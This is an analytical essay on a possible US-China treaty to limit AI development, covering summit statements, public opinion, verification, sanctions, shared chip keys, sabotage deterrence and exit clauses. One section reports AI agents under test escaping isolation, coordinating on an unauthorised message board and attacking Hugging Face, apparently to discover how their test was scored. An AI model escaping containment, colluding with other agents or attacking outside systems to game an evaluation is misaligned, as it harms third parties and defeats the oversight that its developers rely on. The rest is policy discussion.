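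The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions the exchange that the new dialogue was due to hold by November. China may well accept the American version, which resembles the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but if only one side has described a promise in public, it has a weak basis for accusing the other of breaking it.

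The understanding also depends on undefined words, such as "involved". A commander who approves a thousand targets that an AI system has chosen is "involved" even if he spends only a few seconds on each. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

Trump summarized the talks differently to NBC News, saying that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report of the interview. On the same day he told the assembled leaders that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports. The two statements are compatible with a warning system, and perhaps with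 shared testing, but hardly with a cap on training runs.

### Pressure from companies and the public

Much of the pressure for an agreement has come from within the companies it would restrict. More than 1,100 people signed the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, which called for tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Developing these tools would be a smaller measure than a treaty, but it is a necessary step towards one.

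In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and announced a precautionary slowdown. He also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman said OpenAI was slowing down too and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call.

Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed American legislation that would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

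The waiting period is short enough for the United States to try alone. If its lead over China is three to eight months, it could wait between once for 90 days and four times for 60 days each before losing that lead, assuming that China didn't slow down and the lead didn't grow.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competition. The charge has some merit. Roytburg notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, which customers can use but not download, and that only a few rich companies could easily meet the standards they want. But a cap on training would eliminate much of those companies' expected growth, so self-interest explains support for a cap less well than support for expensive testing rules.

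American opinion polls show more caution than enthusiasm about AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a survey of 2,000 adults. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, while 5% wanted fast development without regulation. In the same year, the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the subject, found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% were more excited than concerned.

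These polls are weak evidence of support for an actual treaty. People who want safe AI may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres or to losing a lead over China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The American government is therefore likely to face more public pressure for limits than the Chinese government.

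### The Hugging Face attack as a warning

Supporters of a treaty often hope that a frightening accident will lead to arms control for AI, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons. The best candidate so far is a July 2026 break-in that OpenAI called a "warning shot". OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

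The attack made the danger much easier to explain to governments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke at the September Security Council meeting alongside Altman, whose company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. American officials were already exploring a US-China channel in May because of Mythos, so the attack cannot have prompted the idea and at most added urgency.

People also drew different lessons from it. Delangue told the Security Council that when his staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. He concluded that the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. His conclusion supports spreading powerful models widely, which would make most compute treaties harder to enforce.

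The missile crisis of October 1962 led to agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban that August. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and after the crisis the Soviet Union built many more missiles so that it would not have to back down again. The first limits on long-range missiles came almost ten years later. A warning channel two months after the Hugging Face attack was a quick response by that standard, but we can infer little from it about whether limits will follow.

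The two events also differed in who felt threatened. Kennedy and Khrushchev each faced a rival's nuclear weapons and had to manage the danger personally. In 2026, one American company's software attacked another company and nobody died, so governments could leave the matter to domestic law. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

Finke argues that fear persuaded governments to accept nuclear limits. If so, what national leaders believe about the danger of AI will matter most. In September 2026 a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News. But Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though it needed careful management.

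The Chernobyl disaster is a closer precedent for what governments have done so far. Within five months of the Soviet reactor's explosion in April 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents likely to spread radiation across borders, but it didn't limit the number or size of reactors. Governments can also conceal accidents, as the Soviet Union did with the 1979 anthrax release in Sverdlovsk. A worse AI incident might therefore lead to better reporting rules, a cover-up or a real limit, depending partly on whether the two governments had a workable proposal ready.

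### The case against a treaty with China

In July 2026, two critics, Dodge and Hochberg, argued that AI is a general-purpose capability and that China would cheat on a treaty and use it to catch up.

The fact that AI is a general-purpose technology better supports the argument that limits could harm civilian users than the argument that they would be hard to verify. A limit may hold back hospitals and software companies as well as armies, but a cap on the size of training runs applies whatever the model is for.

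The critics are right that one common type of treaty, a cap on the size of training runs, would help China catch up. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Under a cap, both countries could complete the largest permitted run, so the American advantage would count for less, although American companies could still do many more runs. A limit on each country's total chips could preserve the ratio between them, but China would then have to accept permanent inferiority, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946.

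The Soviet biological weapons programme gives good historical grounds for fearing that China would cheat. But a large secret training run would be easier to detect in China than in the United States. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 117,000 H100s at half their top speed. That is roughly 6% of the computing power China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and less than 1% of what the United States had. If inspectors could sample from all of each country's AI computing during those 100 days, they would need about 50 checks for a 95% chance of finding the run in China, and about 400 for the same chance of finding a run of that size in the United States.

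That comparison doesn't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. American violations would also be more likely than Chinese ones to come out through journalists, lawsuits and employees who can speak without fearing prison. China could reasonably worry about hidden American computing, and the United States about Chinese secrecy, so a treaty would need strong inspections in both countries.

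### China's position and the replies to the critics

At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. The Chinese summary of the summit called for continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent misuse. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts Xi's openness to some boundaries with Trump's opposition to them.

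None of these statements includes a proposal to limit chips or training runs. In its latest five-year plan, China's government calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and it objects to American chip controls. Since 2023 it has argued that all countries have an equal right to develop AI. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it as a way to share AI. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. That gives them their own reason to want control over AI, but not necessarily a reason to want foreign inspectors.

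The United States could offer access to chips in return for limits, since looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. That offer may be losing value. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was many years behind.

People who favour talks don't have to show that China is trustworthy. Lonergan points out that a warning channel leaves the balance of power unchanged. The same is true of sharing basic methods for testing models, provided the methods don't reveal how to build better models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", even though both countries want to avoid a catastrophe.

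AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that some analysts think Trump gained little from his three meetings with Xi that year, while Xi improved his standing in the world. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Defining which AI incidents must be reported would be a realistic goal. The convention that followed Chernobyl defined which accidents governments had to report. Without a similar definition for AI, either country could keep silent about an escaped AI agent and still say it had kept its word.

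## Draft agreements and what would follow a violation

Weapons treaties contain detailed rules for catching violators but very few for punishing them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets no penalties. Inspectors can report a violation, and governments then decide whether to impose sanctions, cut off trade or use force. These measures have had mixed results, and they have nearly always been used against countries much weaker than the United States or China, the two countries whose compliance would matter most under a compute treaty.

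### What violators have faced

The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria for using chemical weapons. Five weeks later Syrian forces dropped sarin on a town, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase they had flown from. Syria used chlorine again the following year. The United States and China both have vetoes, so the council could not punish either of them for breaking a compute treaty.

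In Libya, penalties helped to change the government's conduct. American sanctions had kept US oil companies and their equipment out of the country since 1986. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government negotiated secretly with Britain and the United States. That October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year. Historians disagree about how much the 2003 invasion of Iraq influenced him. Libya was also years away from a bomb, so it gave up less than a country close to one would have.

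Sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing nuclear weapons. The Security Council first imposed them in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, and by 2017 it had banned most of North Korea's main exports and capped its oil imports. North Korea tested five more bombs over those years. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in 2022. North Korean officials have also cited Libya as a reason to keep their weapons, because Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons program in 2003 and NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

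The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto, known as snapback. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that resolution, but could not veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. A compute treaty could borrow the rule, but sanctions are much weaker when major trading partners ignore them.

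Military strikes have delayed nuclear programmes without reliably ending them. Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret programme. But Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. No country has bombed the nuclear sites of a great power. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

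### The most complete draft for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10^24 limit. Anyone can download many of them, so Scher and colleagues try to prevent large improvements to them instead of withdrawing them.

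A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses, such as medical software and self-driving cars.

Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a declared site and register its chips. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

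Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. Enforcing the 16-chip limit would therefore depend heavily on each government searching its own territory, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police work. Those searches would catch a company hiding chips from its government, but they would not expose chips hidden by the government itself.

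The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the treaty's verification. Inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblowers could report secret work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so tracking them would be feasible but intrusive.

Under the draft, any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended. This would avoid the kind of argument that lasted for years over whether Iran was enriching uranium for power stations or bombs.

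An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. The council would take positive decisions by consensus, and its duties would include approving challenge inspections. On their own, those two rules would let either country block an inspection of its own sites.

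The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering and enforcement, which could escalate from sanctions to disrupting a violator's project. Concentrating chips at known sites would make them easier to disable. These powers are more credible against a third country than against the United States or China. If the two agreed to cut off a smaller state's chip supply, it would have few other suppliers. If either of them cheated, the other would have to act against a nuclear-armed rival.

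The plan assumes that both governments will come to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither was worried enough in mid-2025, and they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, still considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely that September, though he saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Shared fear would make both governments more likely to sign and less tempted to cheat. But the agreement is meant to last for decades, and a later government that didn't share the fear would have a reason to cheat and could veto the council's response.

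### Threatening China's chip supply

Another plan would use American control of chips to get China to agree to a deal in the first place. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to "throttle" China's AI development, and offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal in which both countries slow down.

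The threat has some substance. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* cites a forecast that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in a year, which would provide computing capacity equal to less than 1% of what its American competitors would produce. China still depends on foreign machines to make advanced chips. *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) reports that China's own new lithography tools, which print circuits onto silicon, are not ready for production.

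American and allied companies are helping China reduce that dependence. Chiu argues that they speed up work on Chinese tools by servicing equipment in China, and that existing US export rules would let Washington respond. Tech Policy Press calls chipmaking equipment perhaps the most genuine chokepoint in the competition, but says its use is hard to police once the machines are in China. Checks there need Chinese approval and can take weeks. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still repair and upgrade installed machines, so the United States would need its allies' cooperation to make the threat fully effective.

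China can also threaten back, because it supplies much of the world's gallium, germanium and other minerals that manufacturers need for electronics. When the United States reversed its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interpreted the decision partly as an admission that China's pressure had worked, including its control of raw material licences and its antitrust investigations of foreign firms.

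The November 2026 rule on rented chips is a small test of how China might respond to further throttling. China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony but kept open the option of retaliating later, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The newspaper attributes this restraint partly to Xi's wish for stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. China's response suggests that limited pressure need not cause an immediate rupture, but China has not offered to slow its AI development in return.

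Salib's plan requires China to believe American promises to increase pressure if it refuses a deal and ease pressure if it accepts. American policy has given China reasons to doubt both. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, but called a middle path more likely. That could leave China unsure what it would gain by agreeing.

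Throttling chip deliveries is more useful for enforcing a treaty than for obtaining one. If China signed, a credible threat to stop deliveries would give it more to lose by cheating for as long as it needed foreign chips. The threat would weaken as China made more of its own chips, and it would not give China a comparable way to punish an American violation. China might demand something in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or a say over the use of American ones.

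### Chips that need another country's key

A treaty could require each country's chips to run only with a licence signed by other members. Each licence would cover a limited amount of work. If the other members suspected cheating, they would refuse to sign the next licence, and the chips would stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares built-in limits of this kind to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before workers are paid. Fining violators or confiscating their chips is more like collecting unpaid tax afterwards.

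With shared keys, a deadlock stops a violator, whereas a Security Council veto allows it to continue.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a violator could do before its chips stopped. At half their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a day and 2.6 × 10^26 in 30 days. A treaty with a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would need roughly daily licences for a cluster of that size, while monthly licences could work with a ceiling of 10^27.

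Governments would be reluctant to give a rival this power, because the rival could use it in an unrelated trade dispute to stop the AI that hospitals, banks or armies relied on. The treaty could reduce that risk by requiring signatures from any three of five countries. Then no single rival could halt another country's chips, but a violator with two loyal allies could keep its own running, much as allies can protect a violator in the Security Council.

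Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some hardware controls are not ready to deploy. Older chips lack these controls, and a country that made its own chips could leave them out. Finke therefore assumes a treaty without shared keys, which is the safer assumption for an agreement in the next few years.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it was finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a great power would stop a rival from gaining control of a decisive AI system if it could. The threatened power might begin with covert cyberattacks and bomb data centres if those failed. If each side expected this, neither would gain by racing for dominance.

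Threatening to sabotage a rival's training run resembles nuclear deterrence but depends much more on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it doesn't need to know when one is coming. Sabotage has to happen before the run ends. If a country has a 60% chance of noticing the run in time and a 70% chance of then stopping it, the developer still finishes 58% of the time.

Stopping a training run may also be harder than interrupting it. Developers regularly save copies of the model, so a short power cut erases only the work done since the last copy. Destroying chips or large transformers would cause a longer delay. The best-known precedent for such sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium.

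Sabotage is a poor substitute for a treaty because, without one, neither side would know what the other considered intolerable. A state might mistakenly attack a commercial project that a treaty would have permitted, or wait too long because the danger was uncertain. An agreed compute threshold would make the limit clearer. Sabotage is risky even as a last resort for enforcing a treaty, because the threat of it gives states a reason to bury, disperse and hide their data centres, which makes verification harder.

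### How easy leaving should be

A state can also lawfully escape a treaty's limits by withdrawing. Finke surveyed the exit terms of agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer. Most focus on how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none specifies a goal that would end the whole agreement once achieved. The table gives the terms and record of several of these agreements.

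| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | North Korea left in 2003; many members don't accept that its exit was valid |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | No member has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
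| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year, after an initial three | The United States has left twice |

Finke recommends a fixed five-year term for a compute cap. During that time, a new organisation would work out conditions for safely raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and wider social harm. If members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A deadline would stop the limits from lasting longer than needed, but developers who expected the treaty to expire could spend the last year preparing to race.

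A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt data centre will take 12. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

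The calculation is sensible for that scenario, but it gives the remaining members little protection from the country that leaves. A major power that withdrew would already have its data centres. It could hire staff and prepare its code during the notice period, then exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP in little more than a day. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

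An exit clause makes a treaty easier to join because governments can't predict how dangerous or valuable AI will become. It also lets a government that changes its mind leave openly instead of cheating, so the other members learn of its decision. But restraint is worth less to each member if the others may soon leave. In the earlier illustration, the treaty was worth 2 a year and each later year was valued at 90% of the one before, for a total of 20. If there is also a 20% chance each year that the other side leaves, the total falls to about 7. The detection rate needed to deter a breach that would gain the state 50 then rises from about 63% to 75%.

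### Whether a response can arrive in time

The time a nuclear violator needs depends mainly on its stock of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for one bomb. By 2024 their estimate was one or two weeks. Building a usable weapon would have taken months longer. A laboratory that already has a dangerous bacterium can grow a large quantity in weeks, though turning it into a reliable military weapon takes much longer.

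For AI, how soon a violator could begin prohibited work depends on whether it already has the chips. Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more. Their draft agreement leaves the chips in place to preserve existing uses of AI, so a state that broke it could begin immediately.

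The next table shows how much 100,000 H100s could compute at half their top speed during delays of various lengths, assuming the forbidden run begins on the first day of the delay.

| Delay | Length | Possible computation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a daily chip licence | 1 day | 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Longest wait for access in a chemical weapons challenge inspection | 108 hours | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
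| Return of UN sanctions under the Iran deal | 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Finke's notice period | About 120 days | 10^27 FLOP |
| From public exposure of Iran's Natanz plant to the first UN sanctions | Over 4 years | More than 10^28 FLOP |

Governments can act much faster when the great powers agree. The Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But sanctions take months or years to hurt, and Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an American-led army drove it out. Among the responses proposed for AI, only shared keys, a power cut or sabotage could stop a run within days. Cutting off future chips would not affect those already installed.

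The same cluster could reach a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than three hours, so even those responses would probably come too late. A treaty with a ceiling that low would have to stop large runs from starting, for example by keeping most chips switched off or physically separated. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors and governments would have nearly four months to respond.

After training a model, the violator can copy it and hide the copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable disk. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. Inspectors who later found and erased one copy could not be sure there were no others.

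Enforcement after a model has been trained could still limit how the violator uses it. Running the model for millions of users, or using thousands of copies to speed up AI research, takes many chips, and other countries might be able to cut the chips' power or withhold their keys. Governments have most reason to fear secret uses such as hacking and code-breaking, but these might need only a small hidden cluster, so late penalties would be least effective against them.
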